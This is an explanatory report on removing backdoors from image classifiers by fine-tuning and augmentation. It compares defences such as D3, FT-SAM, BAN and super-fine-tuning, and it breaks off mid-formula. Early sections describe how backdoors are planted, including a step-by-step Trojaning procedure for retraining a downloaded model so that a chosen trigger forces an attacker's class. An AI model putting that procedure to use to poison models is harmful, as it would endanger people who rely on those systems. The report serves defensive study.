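# Repairing backdoored classifiers with data augmentation: how the amount of clean data and the variety of augmentations interact

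## What is a backdoored classifier, and what counts as repairing it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". Most are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running labelled examples through the network, measuring its errors with a formula called the loss, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

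A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a white square in the corner of an image, a sticker, a watermark or, in text, a rare word. The class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs is called the target class. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary pictures finds nothing wrong. One way to remove a backdoor is to continue training the model on a small number of trusted examples, along with copies of them that have been altered, for instance by recolouring, blurring or repainting them in another style. The number of trusted examples needed and the number of kinds of alteration needed are related, and much of the confusion about both comes from imprecise counting.

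### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a classifier of US traffic signs. Their dataset held 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square roughly the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit", and added them to the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. Its accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. (A bomb sticker raised the attack's success rate to 94.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by nearly three points.) When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

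The attacker doesn't need to interfere with the training algorithm for this to work. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what training minimises as a sum over clean examples plus a sum over poisoned ones. If every poisoned example carries the target class $t$ as its label, that is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,t)$$

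where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, $x$ is a clean image with true label $y$, and $\tilde{x}$ is an image with the trigger in it. The algorithm treats both sums alike. A large network has room to make both of them small, by classifying signs properly and also detecting the sticker.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and it can be tiny. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition system trained on around 600,000 images. They needed 57 poisoned photographs, about one image in ten thousand, for the attack to work more than 90% of the time. Each photograph showed a face with purple sunglasses pasted on. Most experiments use much higher rates. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks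 and defences, covers rates from 0.1% to 10%.

An attacker can also backdoor a classifier without ever seeing its training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) do this by retraining a finished model. They imagine someone downloading a published driving network, altering it so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a special sign stands at the roadside, and publishing it again. Their method would work on the traffic-sign classifier as follows.

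1. The attacker chooses a shape for the trigger, a small logo say, and an internal neuron (one of the network's units of arithmetic) that responds easily to pixels in that region. The attacker then tunes the colours inside the shape until the neuron's output is as high as it will go. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, on a face-recognition network, the output rises from 0.1 to 10.
2. Lacking the original photographs, the attacker manufactures stand-ins. For each class this means taking a bland average image and adjusting its pixels until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like a real member of the class, but it does the same job in training.
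3. The attacker stamps the trigger on copies of the stand-ins, labels the stamped copies "speed limit", leaves the unstamped ones with their own labels, and retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output.

The unstamped stand-ins preserve the model's ordinary behaviour during retraining. The tuning in step 1 also helps preserve it. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo has a small, even effect on most neurons, so forcing the model to respond to it disturbs the rest of the model's behaviour. Across five networks, including a driving network, their attack added 2.35% test errors on average on the original data. The attack took minutes to hours, while the original training usually takes weeks to months.

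The visible patch is the easiest trigger to picture, and other kinds matter for what follows:

- A blended trigger is a whole picture mixed faintly into the image. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise $k$, so that an image $x$ becomes $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ with a small $\alpha$.
- A warped trigger adds no content at all: Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend every triggered image by the same slight, smooth distortion.
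- An invisible trigger is a pattern too faint to see, which Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, hide in the last binary digit of the colour values, among other ways.
- An input-specific trigger differs from one image to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, compute a separate faint noise for each picture, and Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a generator that makes a new trigger for each input.

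### What the defender has to work with

Suppose a company outsourced the training of its sign classifier, or downloaded one, and now suspects a backdoor. It has the model's weights and can change them. It also has a small clean set, the trusted examples it will use for the repair. With enough trusted data, it could train a new model instead. The company doesn't know the trigger or the target class, or even whether the model has a backdoor. Wu and colleagues describe the same starting point, a backdoored model plus a small subset of clean samples, and note that many defences require it. Guo and colleagues also consider defenders who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers, and so can't repair it by further training.

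The repair uses two standard machine learning techniques, fine-tuning and data augmentation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on much less data than the original training used. It is normally used to adapt a model to a new task, but in a backdoor repair the task stays the same. Gu and colleagues explain that a developer adapting a model can refine the existing weights, or replace the last few layers and retrain only those, and often get excellent results within a few hours on a single graphics processor. In this report, "plain fine-tuning" means training the backdoored model further on the clean set with the ordinary loss and no special augmentation.

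Augmentation changes an example in a way that is meant to leave its correct label unchanged. For instance, the trainer might crop, shift or darken a photograph of a stop sign and keep the label "stop". In ordinary training, this produces more varied examples from a limited dataset and makes the network less dependent on details such as lighting and position. Which changes are safe depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph of a cat leaves its label correct, but mirroring a "turn left" sign turns it into a "turn right" sign, so keeping the old label teaches the network an error.

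### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

Three measurements describe the outcome of a repair. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Without it, a repair that ruined the model could look successful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. A speed-limit sign with a sticker on it that the model calls a speed limit is no evidence of an attack, so Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of the test. Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy, and Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020), in *ConFoc*, insisted on reporting it with the other two.

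Take 100 stop signs with the yellow square on them, and a backdoor whose target class is "speed limit". The numbers below are invented.

| | Speed limit | Stop | Warning | ASR | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 94 | 5 | 1 | 94% | 5% |
| Repair A | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0% | 60% |
| Repair B | 3 | 92 | 5 | 3% | 92% |

Repair A is perfect if judged by ASR alone, but the repaired classifier still misreads 40 out of 100 stickered stop signs, and a car that takes a stop sign for a warning sign may not stop. ASR and recovery accuracy can add up to at most 100%, and the remainder, here 40 points, is the share of triggered inputs assigned to neither the target class nor the correct one. An attacker may be satisfied with those errors. Gu and colleagues built a version of their attack with no target class, in which the square makes the network assign a sign to a random wrong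 class, and the network's accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%.

Combined scores can hide the problem. For example, Wu and colleagues report the defence effectiveness rate, which adds the fall in ASR to 1, subtracts any fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result. If neither repair harms clean accuracy, Repair A scores 0.97 and Repair B 0.955, so the worse classifier scores higher. Wu and colleagues introduced a companion score that replaces the fall in ASR with the gain in recovery accuracy, which gives Repair A 0.775 and Repair B 0.935.

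Recovery accuracy should usually be judged against a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images, rather than against 100%. A sticker covers part of the sign, so even a network without a backdoor will make some mistakes because of it. Gu and colleagues' clean network scored 90.0% on ordinary signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square. A repaired model that recovers 82% of such signs has therefore done about as well as one that was never attacked. Many experiments could include this comparison with little extra work.

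Only a researcher who planted the backdoor can measure ASR or recovery accuracy, since both require the trigger. The company with the suspect sign classifier can measure only clean accuracy. It has to make repair choices, such as how long to train and how strongly to alter the images, without knowing whether the backdoor is going away.

### Counting the data

"More data" can mean four things in a repair by augmentation, and it is easy to run them together:

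- the number of distinct clean examples, meaning photographs of different signs that the defender actually trusts;
- the number of augmentation styles, where a style is one distinct kind of augmentation, such as one filter or one transferred artistic style;
- the total number of altered copies;
- the number of training updates, meaning how many times the training algorithm adjusts the weights.

Suppose one defender has 1,000 clean signs and applies 4 styles to each, and another has 250 signs and applies 16. Both end up with 4,000 altered copies. If they train on the copies in batches of 100, with one update per batch, both make 40 updates in each pass through the data. The two repairs would therefore look identical in a report that gave only the number of images or the length of training. To find out whether clean signs and styles can substitute for each other, an experiment has to vary them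 separately.

The number of updates is the hardest factor to separate from variety. Suppose the defender with 250 signs goes from 4 styles to 16 and keeps the number of passes fixed. The copies rise from 1,000 to 4,000, and the updates per pass from 10 to 40. If the backdoor is weaker afterwards, the cause may be the extra variety, or it may just be four times as much further training. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to give the 4-style run four times as many passes. Random augmentation also makes the number of copies depend on the length of training. When the software draws a fresh random crop of every image at every pass, 250 signs and a single style yield 5,000 altered copies after 20 passes.

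When a clean set is described as a percentage of the training data, the number of distinct clean examples depends on the size of the dataset. Wu and colleagues give several of their fine-tuning defences a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. The counts below show how many images that is for each of the four datasets in their benchmark, based on the sizes they list. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and the other three are general collections of small pictures.

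| Dataset | Classes | Training images | 5% of them | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 1,960 | 46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 25 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 25 |

The same percentage gives a defender twice as many images on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but only a tenth as many per class. It would come to about 430 images on the US traffic signs in the *BadNets* experiment, and about 30,000 on Chen and colleagues' face data, spread over 1,283 people. Describing the size of a clean set therefore requires both the count and the percentage, and when there are many classes, the number of images per class may be more informative than either.

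## Why can fine-tuning on clean data leave a backdoor in place?

A clean set contains no triggered images, so plain fine-tuning never penalises the model for its prediction on one. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how much the weights that respond to the trigger also affect predictions on ordinary images. In the simplest case, those weights don't affect ordinary predictions at all, so the size of the clean set makes no difference.

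### A classifier with two weights

The classifier below is invented, and small enough to solve by hand. It separates stop signs from speed-limit signs using two features. The real feature $c$ is +1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign, so it always equals the correct label $y$. The trigger feature $t$ is 1 if the sign has a yellow square on it and 0 otherwise. The model combines them into a score,

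$$s = a\,c + b\,t, \qquad a = 2,\; b = -5,$$

and the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability of "stop". A negative score means "speed limit", which is the target class.

A clean stop sign scores 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of "stop". Adding the square lowers the score to 2 − 5 = −3, or about 5%. The model classifies every clean sign correctly and every stop sign with the square as a speed limit, so clean accuracy and ASR are both 100%.

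Now fine-tune it. The loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, and the gradient on $b$, which determines how training adjusts that weight, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\,y\,\sigma(-ys)\,t.$$

The last factor, $t$, is 0 on every clean sign, so the gradient on $b$ is exactly zero however many clean signs the defender uses. The gradient is also zero on augmented copies, as long as the augmentation leaves $t$ at 0. In that case, $b$ stays at −5 however many ways the defender darkens, crops and mirrors the signs.

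If the defender had a triggered stop sign with its correct label, removing the backdoor would be easy. Training only on such examples, at a learning rate of 0.01, brings $b$ from −5 to −2 in about 400 steps. At −2 the square exactly cancels the real feature, so the attack stops working. The defender has no such example, so some repairs begin by trying to reconstruct the trigger.

Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step whether or not the data give a reason to. This does act on $b$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies $b$ by 1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995. If $a$ stays at 2, the number of steps needed to bring $b$ to −2 is

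$$n = \frac{\ln(5/2)}{0.000005} \approx 183{,}000.$$

For comparison, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 models for 100 passes over 5% of the training data in batches of 256. Over those steps, about 1,000 in total, weight decay would have moved $b$ from −5 to −4.975.

This example keeps $a$ at 2, but training on clean data would raise it, because a higher score on a correct answer lowers the loss. If $a$ is free to grow, with no weight decay, it passes 5 after about 14,400 steps. Stickered stop signs then score above zero, so the ASR would drop to 0% even though $b$ is still −5. The real feature now outweighs the backdoor, but the backdoor is still there, so a dirty or half-hidden stop sign, with $c$ at 0.5 for example, would still be classified as a speed limit if someone put the square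 on it.

### What an augmentation has to change

Suppose that the augmentation does alter the trigger feature. Each time a clean sign comes up in training, it gets a random value of $t$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$, whatever its label. Averaged over the draws, the gradient on $b$ is now

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = v\, b\; \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(s)\big].$$

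This follows from a standard identity for Gaussian variables, $\mathbb{E}[t\,g(t)] = v\,\mathbb{E}[g'(t)]$. The slope of the logistic function, $\sigma'$, is always positive, so the gradient has the same sign as $b$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, which pulls $b$ towards zero. This happens because $t$ now carries no information about the label, so relying on it only adds noise to the model's scores.

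The speed of the repair depends heavily on the variance. With $v = 1$, a typical draw is about as large as the trigger, and $b$ rises from −5 to −2 in roughly 1,000 steps. With $v = 0.01$, a typical draw is a tenth as large, and the same change takes about 85,000 steps. The variation also has to be independent of the label. If the altered stop signs tended to have higher values of $t$ than the altered speed-limit signs, $b$ would settle at some positive value, and the model would have a new spurious association in place of the old one.

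In this model, an augmentation weakens the backdoor only if it makes a large enough change to $t$, the feature that the trigger changes. Using more augmentation styles doesn't help in itself, since twenty styles that all leave $t$ unchanged do no more than one such style. But because the defender doesn't know the trigger, a wider range of styles may raise the chance that at least one of them changes $t$.

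The pull towards zero looks like weight decay, and the resemblance is exact when the noise is small. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a general version for neural networks. Add small random noise to the inputs, with mean zero, variance $v$ and no correlation between one input and another. Minimising the loss on the noisy inputs is then equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus $v$ times a penalty. For the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for classifiers, and a network with one output $p$, the penalty is the average over the data of

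$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs. The penalty is large where the output changes steeply with the input.

In the two-weight model the output is $p = \sigma(s)$, and its derivative with respect to $t$ is $b\,p(1-p)$. The trigger's part of the penalty is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2\,p(1-p)$. Multiplying this by $v$ and differentiating with respect to $b$ gives $v\,b\,p(1-p)$, the small-noise case of the gradient above. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.105 when $a = 2$, noise along the trigger direction acts as weight decay on $b$ with a strength of about $0.1v$. A variance of 0.005 would match the ordinary weight decay of 0.0005. A variance of 1 gives decay about 200 times stronger than the ordinary decay at first order, though the large-noise correction makes it a bit weaker.

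Bishop assumed small noise, a large data set, and a network flexible enough to fit the average label at each input. The changes made by blurring or repainting a photograph are neither small nor independent from pixel to pixel, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the augmentations used in backdoor repair. Also, in a deep network the penalty applies to the slope of the output, which depends on many weights together, so there is no single $b$ to shrink.

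### Where real networks differ

A real network detects the trigger with neurons that also respond to ordinary features. For example, a neuron that responds to yellow patches responds to both Post-it notes and yellow vehicles in the background. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore changes weights that the backdoor uses, and can damage the backdoor by accident.

Many neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold, and while a neuron outputs zero, its incoming weights get no gradient. If such a neuron responds only to the complete trigger, an augmentation that produces a pattern only partly resembling the trigger may leave the neuron at zero and its incoming weights unchanged.

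Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at what happens to the backdoor as the weights change. They took networks backdoored by four attacks and fine-tuned them on all the available clean images, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line through weight space from each backdoored model to its fine-tuned version, extended it the same distance again, and measured two losses along it. The clean loss is the usual classification loss on clean images. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives triggered images the attacker's label, so a defender wants it high.

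For three of the four attacks (all except BadNets, which uses a visible patch), the clean loss fell steadily along the line from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned one, while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Fine-tuning had improved the model without leaving what Wei and colleagues call the backdoor region, the set of nearby weights at which the attack still works. Further along the line, past the fine-tuned model, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR fell, with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early, because going further would not have reduced the clean loss.

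Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a Taylor expansion, which they offer only as a conceptual aid. If the backdoored weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss, then moving a distance $d$ away raises that loss roughly in proportion to $d^2$. The argument is loose because training minimised the clean and poisoned losses together, so the backdoor loss alone may not be at a minimum. Even if it is, the loss can be flat in some directions. The measurements along the line are better evidence.

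Zhu and colleagues had examined individual neurons two years earlier. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 model with the blended trigger, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images, which lowered the ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The size of each neuron's weights barely changed across the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. To find which neurons the backdoor used, the researchers measured how much adding the trigger to an image changed each neuron's output. The neurons whose output changed most also tended to have the largest weights. During fine-tuning, the gradients on all 512 neurons were tiny, and no larger on those the backdoor used than on the rest.

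They attribute this to the backdoored model already fitting the clean images well, which leaves little error to correct. This differs from the cause in the two-weight model, where $b$ gets no gradient even if the model classifies clean signs badly. Both can occur in a real network. Training longer or with more clean images might help when the gradient is small, but not when it is zero.

Their results with different clean-set sizes suggest that attacks differ in this respect. The numbers below are ASRs after plain fine-tuning on 1%, 5% and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

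| Attack | 500 images | 2,500 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 88.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| Input-aware | 69.5% | 65.9% | 10.4% |
| Trojan | 99.7% | 35.5% | 99.6% |

Using ten times as many clean images barely weakened the blended backdoor, as the two-weight model predicts. It nearly removed the input-aware backdoor, which the model can't explain unless fine-tuning on clean images changes the backdoor's weights. In the Trojan row, 2,500 images weakened the backdoor, but 500 and 5,000 left it intact. This is probably because the outcome varies a lot from run to run, as it would if the repair damaged the backdoor only by accident.

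*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a third explanation, that clean data fail to remove a backdoor because they don't activate it. This is literally true in the two-weight model. For real networks, the paper reports an experiment that activates the backdoor without a trigger. The experiment multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor slightly above or below 1, with the factors chosen to raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. A clean model then makes some scattered mistakes, whereas a backdoored model starts to assign clean images from every class to the target class. Evidently, the backdoor is close enough to the network's ordinary computation that a small change in the weights makes clean images activate it.

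### Three remedies that add no new images

Each of these groups built a repair on its diagnosis. All three use the clean set as it is and change the training objective.

Wei and colleagues' method, D3, searches for the weights farthest from the backdoored ones that still keep the loss on clean data below a limit. Doubling all the weights in the last layer would move them a long way without changing any classification, so D3 keeps the overall size of the weights fixed. It measures distance only in the network's linear layers to reduce the danger of overfitting the small clean set.

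FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\epsilon} \; L(w + \epsilon).$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization first finds the small change $\epsilon$ to the weights $w$ that would raise the clean loss most. It then computes the gradient at the changed weights, where the loss is higher and the gradient larger, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The limit on $\epsilon$ is looser for large weights because the backdoor tends to use them.

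BAN uses a similar repair. Xu and colleagues disturb the neurons as in their experiment, which pushes clean images toward the target class, and train the network to label those images correctly anyway. The training objective is the ordinary loss on clean images plus half the loss on clean images when the neurons are disturbed.

The table compares plain fine-tuning with each remedy on the four attacks that all three papers cover. All figures are ASRs on CIFAR-10, with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data.

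| Attack | Wei and colleagues: plain → D3 | Zhu and colleagues: plain → FT-SAM | Xu and colleagues: plain → BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.5% → 0.7% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 87.8% → 2.0% |
| Blended | 96.1% → 0.2% | 82.2% → 4.9% | 100.0% → 4.1% |
| WaNet | 17.1% → 0.0% | 1.3% → 1.0% | 1.1% → 0.9% |
| Input-aware | 1.7% → 0.1% | 65.9% → 1.1% | 0.5% → 1.5% |

The remedies have little effect on clean accuracy. Over all the attacks in each paper, D3 averaged 91.9% against 92.1% for plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM 92.1% against 91.8%, and BAN 92.4% against 93.4%.

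Results for plain fine-tuning vary widely between the three papers. Only the blended trigger resists it in all three. Against BadNets, it is enough in two papers and hardly works in the third. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 and 25 passes, while Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 and 100 passes, so the weights in Xu's models probably moved much less. (Super-fine-tuning, another repair, relies on large learning rates.) But the other two groups both followed the *BackdoorBench* settings, with the same architecture and poisoning rate, and their results for the input-aware attack still differ by 64 points. A claim that plain fine-tuning works or fails against an attack therefore means little without the training schedule and several repeated runs.

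FT-SAM and BAN would not repair the two-weight model. Both work by finding changes to the weights that raise the clean loss, but when $t$ is 0 the clean loss doesn't depend on $b$, so neither would change $b$. Their success on real networks is good evidence that real backdoors share weights with ordinary classification. An attacker who kept the backdoor's weights separate would presumably defeat both methods.

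D3 would change $b$, but it could reverse the backdoor instead of removing it. With D3's clean-loss limit of 0.1 and the overall size of the two weights fixed, the farthest point from the backdoored model is roughly $a = 2.25$, $b = +4.9$. A stickered stop sign then scores about 7 and is classified correctly, but a stickered speed-limit sign scores 2.6 and is classified as "stop". The ASR would be zero despite this error, because it excludes signs that already belong to the target class, here speed-limit signs.

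Nothing suggests that this happened in the real experiments. Wei and colleagues plotted the repaired network's internal features for BadNets, and the triggered images had returned to the clusters of their own classes. Still, the main results in all three papers include only clean accuracy and ASR, plus the defence effectiveness rate in two of them. Without recovery accuracy, we can't rule out new errors on triggered images from the tables alone.

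The attacker also has some control over the backdoor region. Wei and colleagues designed an attack that makes this region broad and flat, and therefore harder to leave. At the highest of three settings, BadNets still had an ASR of 71% after plain fine-tuning and 55% after FT-SAM, and the blended trigger had 92% after FT-SAM. With D3, their own method, the ASR stayed below 3% throughout. Because they designed both the attack and D3, another group's attempt to break D3 would be stronger evidence, but the FT-SAM results suggest that FT-SAM's earlier success may not last.

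### What can be proved about removal

Experiments of this kind can't rule out a better attack, so some theorists have asked what can be guaranteed against any attacker with realistic computing power. Their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show what a malicious trainer with complete control over the model can do. If digital signatures are secure, as most internet security assumes, the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Tests of clean accuracy therefore can't detect the backdoor. For two simple families of model, and under other cryptographic assumptions, they prove that inspecting the weights and the training data doesn't help either.

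They also considered a buyer who gives up on detecting backdoors and just runs some more gradient descent on the model. The signature-based backdoors survive this because the gradient is zero, as in the two-weight model, and here the attacker can design the backdoor to guarantee it. They leave open whether the backdoors that withstand inspection of the weights can also be made to survive further training.

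The same paper analyses a defence that adds random noise to each input just before classification. The defence works if the defender knows an upper limit on how much the trigger changes an input and uses noise somewhat larger than that limit. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare a trigger that evades it, for example by making a larger change. Noise strong enough to cover every possible trigger may make the classifier useless on clean inputs. Augmentation in a repair has the same problem, because it must change inputs as much as the trigger does, and the defender doesn't know how much that is.

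A defender can still remove a backdoor without detecting it if the task is simple enough. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their idea comes from an old trick for correcting faulty programs, such as one that adds numbers correctly on most inputs but not all. To compute $x + y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program work out $x + u$ and $y - u$, and has it add the results. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer. This works because it replaces the suspicious input with random ones, on which the program is usually right.

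For a model that predicts numbers, their method works as follows when the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs:

1. Draw two random points that lie on a straight line with the input in question. Each point on its own must look like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its prediction at both points and extend the line between the two predictions to the input in question.
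3. Repeat with new points and take the median, which limits the influence of any bad predictions.

This needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features $n$. Learning a linear function from scratch, by comparison, takes a number of examples proportional to $n$. However, the error can grow by a factor proportional to $n$. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials. For a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model.

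These results require the suspect model only to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest labelled sample. The other assumptions are about the task. The true labels must be close to one of these simple functions, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. Nobody has shown that photographs of traffic signs satisfy either condition, and the results are presented as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

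The objection to noise-based defences applies more directly to image repair. Averaging a model's predictions over slightly altered versions of an input assumes that most of the nearby predictions are correct. An attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without visibly affecting overall accuracy. The 2024 method avoids this problem because it queries points drawn from the entire distribution. Mild augmentation, by contrast, samples only the neighbourhoods of clean images, and the backdoor may lie well outside them.

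The cryptographic result of 2022 also has a limit that matters for most attacks in this field. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, drawn from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. In that case the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggered inputs from untriggered ones, so a defender with as many labelled observations of both as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't be planted this way. This argument doesn't apply to the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because their trainer tampers with the model or with the randomness of its training.

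Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not removing the backdoor. It also requires representative examples of the trigger, which the company with the suspect sign classifier lacks. Full access to the weights doesn't provide these examples, and an attacker can make them even rarer.

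## How much clean data does a repair need?

A defender without triggered examples uses the clean set both to weaken the backdoor and to keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs while its weights change. These goals need different amounts of data. Recent methods can bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero with 1% of the training data, but with so few images the repaired model may lose many points of clean accuracy. Plain fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even with 100% of the training data.

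In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested the blended trigger with a defender who had a clean version of the model's whole training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 images. After 100 passes of plain fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still 97.8%. The paper's title is mostly fair despite this result, because changing the learning rate was enough to make fine-tuning work.

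### Larger steps instead of more data

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Sha and colleagues found that at a rate of 0.0001 backdoors survived 100 passes, at 0.001 they faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within a single pass. But the high rate also damaged clean accuracy. Their method, super-fine-tuning, therefore alternates between high and low rates:

1. The rate starts at 0.0003, climbs in a straight line to 0.1, and comes back down to 0.0003. This cycle repeats for about ten passes through the data.
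2. For the remaining passes, the rate keeps cycling, but its maximum is only 0.001.

The high learning rates are meant to remove the model's response to the trigger, and the low ones to preserve or restore its ordinary accuracy. Larger steps move the weights further, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning moves them in a useful direction but stops too early. Changing the learning rate would do little for the two-weight model, because the gradient on the backdoor's weight is zero.

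With all 50,000 images, super-fine-tuning lowered the blended trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to 8.1% and kept clean accuracy at 93.7%. With 20% of the images (10,000), the ASR was 4.4%. With 10% (5,000), the repair failed, leaving an ASR of 95.4%. The repair seems to need between 5,000 and 10,000 images, but raising the maximum learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 changed this requirement. On CIFAR-100, with the blended trigger and 5,000 images, the higher rate lowered the ASR from 98.8% to 0.4%.

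On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images, raising the maximum learning rate to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A higher learning rate can therefore substitute for clean data in removing the backdoor but not in preserving accuracy. Sha and colleagues recommend a maximum of 0.1 for defenders with plenty of data and a higher one for those with less.

The failure at 10% may have little to do with the variety of the images. The phase with a high learning rate lasts a fixed number of passes, so a smaller clean set also means fewer updates at a high rate. Sha and colleagues give 500 as the number of iterations in their schedule. If this is the length of each climb, and if they fine-tune in batches of 256, as in the original training, then ten passes over 5,000 images take 200 updates. With a maximum of 0.1, the rate reaches only about 0.04 before the maximum drops. It reaches about 0.08 with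 10,000 images, and 0.12 with 5,000 images and a maximum of 0.3. On this reading, the repair worked when the rate climbed high enough, and a defender with 5,000 images could have kept the maximum at 0.1 and made more passes. An experiment that used the same number of updates for each clean-set size would test this.

Neural Attention Distillation, a method from 2021, is designed to get more out of a small clean set by using a second model as a guide. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean set to make a teacher. The original model, the student, then trains on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer responds most strongly. Each image therefore gives the student a detailed target inside the network as well as a label for its output.

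The method has a weakness when clean data are scarce. The teacher is fine-tuned on the same clean images the student uses, and if plain fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, the student learns from a teacher that still has it. In Sha and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation did not remove the blended backdoor. Only super-fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, did.

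### Removal with 1%, accuracy with 5%

More recent methods need less clean data because they imitate the trigger's effect inside the network. Adding the trigger to an image shifts its latent representation, the list of numbers the network computes in the layer just before the final scores. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct this shift from clean images alone.

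For each class $k$, they compute the smallest single shift $s_k$ that would make the model assign every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j \ne k$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the latent representation of image $i$, and $w_k$ holds the final layer's weights for class $k$. Planting a backdoor makes the target class unusually easy to reach, so its shift tends to be unusually short. The defender looks for a class whose shift is shorter than average by at least 2 standard deviations (3.5 on Tiny ImageNet) and takes it to be the target class $p$. Fine-tuning then minimises

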